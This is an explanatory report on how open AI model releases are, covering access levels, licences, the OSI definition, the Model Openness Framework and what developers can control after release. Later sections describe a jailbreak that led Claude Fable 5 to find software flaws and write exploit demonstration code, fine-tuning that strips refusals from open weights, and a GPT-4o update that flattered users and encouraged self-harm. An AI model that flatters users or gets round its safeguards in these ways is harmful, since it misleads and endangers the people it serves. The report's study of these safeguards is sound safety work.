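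Google did this with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on 28 October 2026 and gave first to a selected group of cybersecurity defenders. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google planned to add trusted partners through its Fairwind Program, and that there was no public API on 29 October. On 10 November, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the US (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). The subscription is expensive, but it isn't a form of vetting, because Google doesn't choose who subscribes.

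Meta reviewed applications for the first LLaMA model's weights case by case, but the weights leaked about a week after it began taking requests. Vetting who can download a model is much less reliable than vetting who can use it as a service, because one approved person can pass the files to everyone else. Users of a service can share a password, but the company can cancel the account.

Some developers who require a form before download review each applicant, while others approve anyone who registers and accepts the terms. The second approach records who downloaded the model but excludes almost nobody, so the weights are effectively public.

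Evaluators, who test a model's abilities and safety, may receive deeper access than any customer. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could give auditors full access before a release. The access evaluators need depends on the test. They can check an app's filters through the app itself, but they need deeper access to run the fine-tuning tests that a release calls for. An announcement that outside experts tested a model is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies what access they had.

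A developer can give different groups different levels of access to the same model, such as API access for the public and fine-tuning for two government laboratories. In its list of retiring models, OpenAI suggests that customers of a cybersecurity preview model switch to "the most capable cyber model available to you", which implies that it also gives some customers access to a stronger model than others.

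### Examples from late 2026

The table lists each model under the most open level available to the general public, so a model with both an app and an API appears under API access.

| Level | Examples in late 2026 | Older examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | OpenAI's internal mathematics model | Flamingo; Gopher and Imagen as first announced |
| Hosted access | Midjourney v7, as listed in February 2026 | Muse Spark at its April 2026 launch; DALL·E 2 in its first months |
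| API access | GPT-6.2 Astra; Claude Opus 5.5; Gemini 4 Carbon since 10 November | Claude 4 |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Gemini 3.5 Flash, as listed in June 2026 | GPT-5 |
| Downloadable weights | Amazon Ergo; Kimi K3.1 Pro; Muse Spark Open; gpt-oss; Nemotron | Llama 4; DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code with use restrictions | Apertus 1.5 | BLOOM |
| Fully open | Olmo 3 | GPT-J; Pythia |

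Bengio and colleagues chose Flamingo, Claude 4, GPT-5, Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and BLOOM as examples for their table. The closed examples go out of date faster than the open ones. OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its API on a date it chooses, but DeepSeek R1 will remain an open-weight model because other people have copies.

### One company at several levels

Most large developers now have models at several levels of access, although whole companies are often described as open or closed. OpenAI keeps its mathematics model internal, offers GPT-6.2 Astra through its API and makes gpt-oss available for download. Google offers Carbon as a service, lets customers fine-tune some older Gemini models and publishes the weights of its Gemma 4 models under the Apache licence. Amazon kept its earlier Nova models closed before it released Ergo.

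Meta changed course twice in 2026. After building its reputation in AI on the downloadable Llama models, it launched Muse Spark in April without releasing the weights. In August it released Muse Glimmer, which is more accurately described as a smaller model derived from Muse Spark, with 30 billion parameters, than as an open version of Meta's strongest model, as Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI* presented it.

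In October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes it as a version of a model that Meta already had. But Meta gave the downloadable version additional safety training, so test results for the hosted model may not apply to it.

Meta still keeps its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had recently suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

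## What an open release contains and what its licence allows

Companies call a release open whether they publish everything they used to make a model or little more than its weights. Checking the claim means finding out which files the developer has published and what the licence on each one allows. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) calls the range of published files "completeness" and reserves "openness" for the licences. The distinction is useful because a developer can publish many files under strict licences, or only a few under permissive ones.

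### Which files to look for

| Component | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Run and fine-tune this exact model |
| Architecture | Write new software that can run the weights |
| Inference code | Run the model the way its developer does, without guessing at settings |
| Training code | See how the developer trained the model, and repeat the method on other data |
| Training data | Search for a particular text, or remove a source and retrain |
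| Description of the data | Learn what kinds of sources went in, and collect similar ones |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Find out when in training the model picked up an ability or a fact |
| Evaluation code and data | Rerun the developer's tests and check the published scores |
| Documentation | Learn the intended uses, the known faults and what the other files contain |

Papers often describe in words what the code would show exactly. For instance, a paper may mention that the team removed low-quality web pages, but only the filtering code shows what counted as low quality.

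Training data usually has several parts, and a developer may publish only some of them. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists pre-training data, fine-tuning data and preference data separately. Preference data records the answers people liked better. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot refuses certain questions may learn little from billions of pre-training web pages if the refusals came from a few thousand fine-tuning examples.

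Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study that depended on them. Researchers added new information to the training data of Olmo, Ai2's model family, and then watched the model memorize or forget it. The final weights would have shown only what the model remembered at the end of training.

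Published test results are much less useful without the code used to produce them. A score can depend on the wording of the questions, the number of attempts and how the marking software scores nearly correct answers. White and colleagues report that outsiders often can't reproduce developers' results because the developers disclose too little about how they got them.

### How to read the licence

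A release can carry one licence for its code, another for its weights and none for its data. Many models have no clear licence. White and colleagues cite a count of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in which about 65% of models and 72% of datasets had no licence. *Open Source AI Discovery* reports an "unknown" licence for 58% of the models in its sample, and either Apache 2.0 or MIT, another standard software licence, for 28%. Someone who can download a model without a licence may still have no permission to use it.

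Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences, which allow almost any use. A business can build a product on a model released under either one without asking the developer. Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" copyright licence, as well as rights under the contributors' patents. People who pass the work on must include the licence, keep its notices and mark the files they changed. The MIT License is much shorter and has no patent clause. It lets people "deal in the Software without restriction" if they keep the notice. According to Lambert, DeepSeek uses MIT and Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for its Qwen models.

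Some licences are free only for companies below a certain size. The Llama 4 licence required a company to get separate permission from Meta if its products had "greater than 700 million monthly active users in the preceding calendar month". The clause counts users as of the model's release date, so it applies to a few of Meta's largest competitors but not to a start-up that passes the threshold later.

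Newer licences often set a threshold in dollars. Lambert reports that companies offering Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open as a service need a separate agreement above $20 million. MiniMax M3 has a threshold of $20 million a year, and the GLM-5.3 licence requires a security review above $10 billion. A cloud company with a few hundred business customers could easily reach $20 million without ever reaching Meta's threshold of 700 million users.

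Some of these licences also have naming rules. Products that use Llama 4 must carry the words "Built with Llama". A product that uses Kimi K3 must display that name if it has more than 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Lambert says such rules have largely never stuck.

**Use restrictions.** BLOOM's licence forbids anyone from using the model for certain purposes, such as "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", and people who distribute a modified version must pass the restrictions on. Llama, Muse and MiniMax M3 come with acceptable-use policies. The terms for the first three generations of Google's Gemma went further and let Google restrict use remotely, but Google replaced them with Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4.

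The licence of the underlying model also matters. White and colleagues found people fine-tuning models that had restrictive licences and publishing the results under Apache 2.0, which they had no right to do. A company that relies on the Apache label may break the original terms without knowing they exist. Some licences also forbid training other models on a model's outputs, which rules out distillation.

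Lawyers need time to review custom licences even when the restrictions seem harmless. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the open-source software company Red Hat, says their unfamiliar and unclear wording creates "a degree of legal risk" that real open-source licences avoid. Red Hat has an interest in open-source licensing, but Lambert also notes that courts have not tested many of these terms. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, a licence that relies on copyright may bind fewer people than its owner thinks.

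The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, wrote the permissive OpenMDW licence to deal with part of this problem. It covers a release's weights, code, data and documentation together, so users don't have to work out whether a licence written for software applies to a file of numbers. In May 2026 Nvidia announced that it would use OpenMDW for future Nemotron models. According to OpenMDW (2026), 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers were under the licence by the end of August, a small number beside the millions of models on Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative for approval in August.

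### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software and approves licences that meet it. That definition requires a program to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. Nobody had settled the equivalent for AI models. OSI published its answer, version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, on 28 October 2024.

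The definition lists four freedoms. People must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer has to supply three things:

- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system".
- **Code:** the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under licences that OSI has approved.
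- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, under terms that OSI has approved.

In the data information, the developer must describe all the training data, including any it can't share, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered the data. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or for sale and say where to get it, but does not have to publish every dataset. A model can therefore be open source under this definition without being fully open, since a fully open model's training data can be downloaded.

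OSI's requirements for open source AI are the same for a whole system, a model or a set of weights. OSI would not call gpt-oss "open source weights", because OpenAI published neither the training code nor detailed information about the training data. The weights are released under Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved licence, which sets out what people may do with them but doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish anything else.

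Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. According to the Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, and BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components, had unsuitable terms, or both. OSI says these results are not certificates, and it doesn't plan to review individual AI systems. Developers therefore judge for themselves whether their models meet the definition, and readers have to check those claims themselves.

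It is harder than it should be to work out what data a developer must release, because the Open Source Initiative's documents differ. Its definition requires a list of public datasets and directions for finding them. Its FAQ goes further and requires developers to share any data that people may legally copy and redistribute. Its checklist lists datasets as required components but also includes instructions for when they are missing. The text of the definition ought to take priority, but a developer that wants to avoid a dispute should publish whatever data it legally can.

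### Is a description of the data enough?

A stricter definition would require developers to release the training data itself. The Open Source Initiative's main objection is that developers often have no right to publish it. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* gives the example of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, which its hosts took down after an allegation of copyright infringement. Sharing the Pile appeared to be legal in Japan, but its legal status in the European Union was unclear. If a model had to come with its data, Pythia might count as open source in Japan but not in the United States, and might lose the label years after its release even though the model had not changed.

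The law can also let developers train on data that they may not publish. All Things Open points out that the EU's exceptions for text and data mining let developers train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them. A strict rule that open releases must include their training data would leave open-source developers with less data than their closed competitors, who could train on the same works without disclosing it. OSI expects that such a rule would reduce open-source AI to a tiny niche.

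Medical models are probably the strongest argument for OSI's compromise. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, but it can describe them well enough for another hospital to prepare its own records in the same way and train a similar model. Institutions that use federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling their data, may have no single dataset to publish. OSI also argues that people who modify a model don't usually start from its original data. The volunteers who helped write the definition considered the training code more important than the data.

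Critics reply that data does for a model what source code does for a program. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that withholding the data withholds part of the source, because the weights encode statistical patterns from it. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports that critics also worry about reproducibility, transparency and security.

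The critics' argument is strongest for research on models. From a description of the training data, readers might learn that 8% of the text came from news sites, but not whether it included a particular false story. Nor can they check that the description is accurate. OSI's own example of the benefits of open-source AI, the Olmo study of memorizing and forgetting, used the full training dataset. The researchers could not have done it on a model that met OSI's definition with only a description of its data.

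It is also unclear how much detail is "sufficiently detailed". While the definition was still a draft, OSI wrote that Falcon would fail even with a suitable licence, because its developer didn't share data information. OSI's later FAQ listed Falcon among the models that would probably pass with a different licence. OSI reached opposite conclusions about the same model, so two companies could easily disagree about another. The phrase "substantially equivalent" doesn't help much, since testing for equivalence could require a training run that costs millions of dollars.

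*The data requirement*, a discussion on OSI's forum, suggested a compromise that would require enough information "to allow someone to replicate the entire dataset". For a model trained on web pages, this could mean publishing the addresses, collection dates and filtering code, without republishing anyone's text. Researchers would have had much more to work with. But web pages change and disappear, and the proposal would still exclude the hospital.

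A description of the training data is a reasonable minimum for people who want to build a similar model, but it is a poor substitute for the data when they want to audit an existing one. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, took a similar view when it supported the definition. It accepted that full datasets are hard to share while working to make open datasets more common. The argument has continued, and in November 2026 the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a series of meetings on the definition's future.

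### The Model Openness Framework

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework lists 17 components and ranks models in three classes instead of passing or failing them. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026) describes the classes, of which Class I is the most complete.

| Class | What the developer publishes | What this adds for users |
|---|---|---|
| III: Open Model | Architecture, final weights, a technical report or research paper, evaluation results, model card, data card | They can use, fine-tune and redistribute the model, and build products on it |
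| II: Open Tooling Model | Everything in Class III, plus training code, inference code, evaluation code and evaluation data | They can understand the training process and check the benchmark claims |
| I: Open Science Model | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, training datasets, data-processing code and intermediate checkpoints | They can audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model |

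Every component must also have an open licence, one that lets people use, study, change and redistribute it for any purpose. BLOOM comes with far more files than most models, but its licence does not meet this requirement, so White and colleagues call it "source-available" rather than open. GPT-J, an older model under Apache 2.0, counts as open. Smith and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1 reached Class III in January 2025 because its developer released the weights and described the training but kept the data private.

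OSI's definition doesn't line up with the framework's classes, although OSI describes it as a bar laid across them. OSI requires the data-processing code, which the framework calls for only in Class I. It treats the model card and evaluation results as optional, although the framework requires them even in Class III. A Class II release can therefore fail OSI's definition because it lacks the filtering code, and a release that meets the definition can miss Class III because it has no model card. The framework puts more weight on documentation, while OSI is mostly concerned with whether someone could rebuild the model.

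### Pass or fail, classes and scores

Basdevant and colleagues sort measures of openness into binary ones, gradients and scores. OSI's definition is binary. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) calls it a "take it or leave it approach". A binary measure suits a government that wants to fund open-source AI or a company that needs a purchasing rule, because both need a yes or no for each model. But it puts a model that comes with most of its data in the same group as one that comes with only its weights.

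Gradients, such as the levels of access or the framework's three classes, capture more of the differences between releases. They also assume that developers open components in a certain order. Under the framework, a developer that publishes its training data but not its evaluation code gets no credit for the data, because it hasn't released everything Class II requires.

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* avoids this problem by awarding points for access to the weights, their licence, disclosure of the training method, and the data. It converts the total, out of 18, to a scale from 0 to 100. The score depends on how its designers weight the parts. A closed model with an API gets two points for access, and a model with downloadable weights gets three. On that item, publishing the weights adds less than 6 points out of 100, though a good licence adds more. People who need to run a model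 offline would count that difference for much more, so the scores for each part, which Artificial Analysis said it would also publish, are more useful to them.

Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* recommends describing what is open at each layer, including the data, code, weights and documentation, without deciding how open every model should be. In June 2026 the G7's digital ministers also rejected a simple division of models into open and closed, according to TechTarget. A layer-by-layer description takes longer to read than a score, but it is the only one of these measures that lets a hospital check whether it may use the model and a researcher check whether she can search the data.

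### Releases that claim more than they contain

Researchers use the term "open-washing" for marketing a system as open while withholding what people need to examine or reuse it. It isn't always deliberate. White and colleagues point out that many developers don't realise open-source licences were designed for ordinary software. Someone who puts Apache 2.0 on a file of weights may believe this makes the model open source.

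A licence can therefore make a model seem more open than it is. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report had an OSI-approved licence, but that this doesn't mean they meet the OSI's definition of open source AI.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none "ships the data recipe the OSI definition asks for". Its chart uses three ratings (yes, partial or gated, and no) and cites "Mozilla analysis, Aug 2026" as its source. The ten points printed with the chart as "the OSI definition" come from OSI's older definition of open-source software. They cover matters such as redistribution and discrimination against fields of work, and none is about training data. The data recipe requirement must come from the 2024 AI definition, so the printed list doesn't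 show how Mozilla judged the data.

The result is still plausible for the best-known models, whose developers seldom say much about their data. But some developers do publish their data recipes. OLMo passed OSI's trial, and the introduction to Mozilla's own report praises a Swiss consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code. Presumably neither model was among the sixteen. People who pick a model because it is famous will probably not get the data recipe, and those who need one will probably have to look beyond the most popular models.

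### The checklist applied to three releases

Gpt-oss, Nemotron 3 Nano and Olmo 3 have downloadable weights, and their developers describe all three as open. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025.

| | gpt-oss | Nemotron 3 Nano | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inference code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No, only a brief description | Much of it | Yes |
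| Intermediate checkpoints | No | The base model | Yes |
| Evaluations | Results, and code for some tests | Results and code | Results and code |
| Documentation | Model card | Technical report and model card | Technical report and model card |
| Licence for the weights | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia's own at launch | Apache 2.0 |
| Meets OSI's definition? | No | Doubtful | Very probably |
| Model Openness Framework | Class III at most | Class II at most | Probably Class I |

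Gpt-oss qualifies for Class III only if the few lines about training data in its model card count as a data card. It more clearly fails OSI's definition, because the release doesn't include the training code.

Nemotron is the hardest to judge. Its missing data rules out Class I but not necessarily OSI's definition, which lets a developer withhold data it can't share if it describes that data in enough detail. The licence is the more obvious obstacle, because OSI hasn't approved Nvidia's own terms and a strict reader of the framework might reject them too. If OSI approves OpenMDW, later Nemotron models won't have the licence problem, and whether they meet OSI's definition will depend on how well Nvidia describes the data it withholds.

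The first OLMo passed OSI's trial, and Ai2 has released its successor, Olmo 3, in much the same way. Apertus 1.5 would match Olmo 3 on most of the files, but its use policy makes the licence row harder to fill in, because both OSI and the framework require that people be free to use a model for any purpose.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model did well on a chemistry exam because the questions were in its training data. With Olmo 3, she can search the data to find out. With Nemotron, she can search only the data Nvidia published, so if she doesn't find the questions, they may still be in the part it kept back. With gpt-oss, she can only look for indirect signs, such as whether the model can recite the questions word for word. A company building a translation app may not care whether it can search the training data and could reasonably choose the model that translates best.

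Olmo 3 easily ranks first because it matches or beats the other two on every row of the table. BLOOM and gpt-oss are harder to rank. A linguist can search BLOOM's published training data to investigate which texts taught it a minority language, which she can't do with gpt-oss. But a clinic that wants a chatbot to explain test results to patients is not allowed to use BLOOM, because the licence forbids interpreting medical results. The gpt-oss licence, Apache 2.0, contains no such ban, although medical law still applies and the model may not be good enough for the job.

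A writer can compare BLOOM and gpt-oss without ranking them by saying that BLOOM has more published components and gpt-oss has fewer restrictions on use.

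## What the developer can still control afterwards

A developer that objects to how someone is using its model can point to the licence or the terms of service. Whether it can stop the use in practice depends mostly on whose computers run the model.

### Five means of control

A company that runs its own model can withdraw access to it, correct its faults, watch how people use it, filter requests and answers, and block accounts. When a developer publishes the weights, most of these controls pass to the companies that host the model or build products on it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models.

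| Means of control | Hosted access | API access | Open weights on a third party's service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw access | Developer | Developer | The host, on its own service only | Nobody, for copies people already have |
| Correct a fault | Developer, for everyone at once | Developer, though some customers may stay on an older version for a time | The host decides whether to install the new version | Each user decides |
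| Watch use | Developer | Developer sees the requests, but not always what they are for | The host | Only the user |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Developer | Developer; the customer can add filters | The host | The user, who can also remove them |
| Block an account | Developer | Developer blocks customers, who can block their own users | The host | There is no account to block |

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI found a similar fault in that model, it could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't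 replace the copies people had already downloaded.

A provider with an API can see requests but may not learn much about their purpose. If a tutoring company sends it thousands of homework questions, the provider sees the questions but not the pupils. If the company runs the model from downloaded weights instead, the provider doesn't see the questions either. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for indirect signs, such as abuse of a similar model that they host themselves, or altered versions that people post publicly. Developers can also put hidden signals in a model's weights or outputs to help trace copies, but people who hold the weights can often remove these signals.

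Developers can publish a filter together with the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily disable it. The filter is still worth supplying, since most users don't want to misuse the model, and a small business may not have the staff to build its own.

When a third party hosts open weights, the host has all five controls instead of the developer. Each host chooses its own filters, so the same model may answer a request on one platform that it refuses on another. The developer can ask a host to stop offering a model, but it has little legal basis for insisting if it released the weights under Apache 2.0, because that licence is irrevocable.

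### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had to use the first of these controls at very short notice in June 2026. It had launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

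At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. By several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than at chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

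Anthropic complied but objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too.

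Anthropic also doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It wrote that if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", developers would have to stop launching new models almost entirely. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted such decisions made through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

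According to the later post, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic reports that it then ran the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code.

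This comparison is the best evidence for Anthropic's objection, although it comes from the company whose product was switched off. It suggests that the Amazon technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out someone finding a more serious jailbreak, which Anthropic itself considered likely in the long run.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

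In the meantime, Anthropic had made one technical change, training a new classifier (a small AI system that checks requests and answers) to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that one technique, so it is little evidence of how Fable 5 would handle a new one.

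Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes early access for government testers, rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it.

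Anthropic could do all this because users reached the model only through services that it or its cloud partners ran. When Anthropic repaired a filter on those services, customers got the new version as soon as they logged in.

Suppose Anthropic had instead posted the weights on 9 June. An order three days later could have stopped Anthropic from distributing them and required American websites and cloud companies to remove them. But nobody would have had a complete list of the people who had already downloaded the files, many of them outside the United States. A downloaded model runs without any connection to its developer, so Anthropic could not have switched off those copies. Law-abiding companies might have deleted theirs, but nobody could have checked that everyone else had. Anyone running their own copy could also have left out the new classifier.

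### How far a release is irreversible

Developers can open a closed model later, but they can't close an open one. As Bengio and colleagues write in their 2026 report, "Sharing model weights is irreversible". This is true of the files, but the effects of a release may be less permanent, because several things can limit how many people keep using a model.

The developer's most direct remaining control is removing the model from hosting sites. Bengio and colleagues say that Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and that this is a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Someone who wants a model for a prank may give up when the first link doesn't work. More determined people can look for a copy posted elsewhere or ask someone who kept one. Removal therefore works best soon after a release and when few people want the model, so it would work badly for one as popular as gpt-oss-120b.

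Hosting sites also have to find the altered versions. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Sites can ban these versions, but an uploader can rename one and leave out the original terms of use. Tse and colleagues warn that restrictions on the original model don't reliably carry over to the copies.

Users may also move from a faulty version to a newer one. Many probably do, since newer models tend to be better, and a company with a support contract may update routinely. This reduces accidents but does much less to prevent misuse, because someone who wants the old model for its weak safeguards has a reason to keep it. A business may also stay with an old version because its product works and testing a new version costs money. Tse and colleagues point out that if many products rely on the same old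 model, one uncorrected flaw can make them fail in similar ways.

Hardware is a more serious obstacle for the largest models. Even with each weight stored in four bits, the 1.1 trillion weights of Amazon's Ergo would take up about 550 GB and need seven data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each. Few people own such equipment. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, which can afford both the computers and the people to run them.

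But people can rent processors by the hour, or use a host that does little to check its customers. Smaller models avoid the problem; gpt-oss-20b, for example, runs on an ordinary computer. Once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, other people can use it without knowing how to remove them. Hardware also tends to get cheaper, so in a few years a small company may be able to run a model that only a large one can run today.

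A developer should therefore assume that a release is permanent when it considers the worst that someone could do with the model. For more ordinary harms, such as those from a fault that makes the model give bad medical advice, the developer can still do a lot of good by publishing a corrected version, warning known users and asking the main hosting sites to replace the old file.

### Leaks and theft

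Developers can also lose control of weights they never meant to publish. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023 without a break-in, because Meta had already sent the weights to approved researchers. Once the files were on 4chan, an anonymous message board, Meta's application form and list of approved users did little to limit who could get the model.

To steal a closed model, a thief has to reach the weights where the developer or its cloud supplier stores them. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. They also reported that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that measures such as securing the hardware supply chain would probably take years. A stolen model could be worse than a released one, because the developer had no chance to prepare it for release and the thieves have no reputation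 or customers to protect.

Their statement about theft now needs a qualification. On 10 November 2026 Fireworks AI, an American start-up that holds models and data for its customers, said that intruders had gained access to some customers' datasets and to incomplete model weights. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered the misuse of internal credentials on 6 October and began notifying customers the next day, when it had found no sign that anyone had reached their models or datasets. On 24 October attackers got into its development machines by exploiting a security incident at a cloud supplier.

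This is a publicly confirmed case of unauthorised access to weights, but a modest one. The weights were incomplete, so they may not be usable, and they belonged to customers of a hosting company rather than to a leading developer. Access also doesn't prove that the intruders kept a copy. It is more worrying that Fireworks' first disclosure was incomplete, even though it was made in good faith as far as anyone knows. Companies may take weeks to discover that someone has accessed their weights, and some may never find out, so the lack of confirmed cases before 2026 was only weak evidence that there had been none.

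Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that six AI companies based in China had used distillation on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The developer of a copied model can block the accounts involved, but it can't take back answers already sent. It still has sole possession of the weights, and the copy is a different model that may lack some of the original's abilities.

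### Safeguards that remain in the weights

People who download a model get only the safeguards in its weights, such as trained refusals. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can remove these refusals, and that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens them by accident. Researchers have tried to build refusals that resist tampering, but several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, have defeated them.

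O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the others, they removed documents about biology topics that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves, so that they could study the method safely.

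Their filter began with a list of suspicious terms. The strict version removed any document containing at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents for pre-training and 9.36% of those for a shorter final training phase. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept the ones that seemed harmless, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

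To test what the models had learned, the researchers used a published multiple-choice test with four answers to each question. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer without reading the question. They also made a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing.

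The researchers then trained the models further on text about the missing topics to see how easily they could learn the material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the team's best post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

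O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much for someone who already has the equipment, and suspect that finding good training material would be harder. Their filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Adding a second safeguard helped with this, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. Filtering seems to work for specialised facts but not for general tendencies, such as writing insults, which a model can learn from almost any text.

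**Effects on useful abilities.** O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Bengio and colleagues accept the roughly tenfold advantage over later safeguards but warn that filtering may also affect beneficial abilities. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on the O'Brien study, note that its filter removed many harmless documents. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate closely connected abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

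These positions are mostly compatible. A model trained on less text about viruses can be just as good at history, and the tests would show no loss. Vaccine researchers are the most likely to notice a difference, because the papers they need resemble the ones the filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. Their models were also small and weak by the standards of 2026, so the results may not carry over to a model that someone would choose for advanced research.

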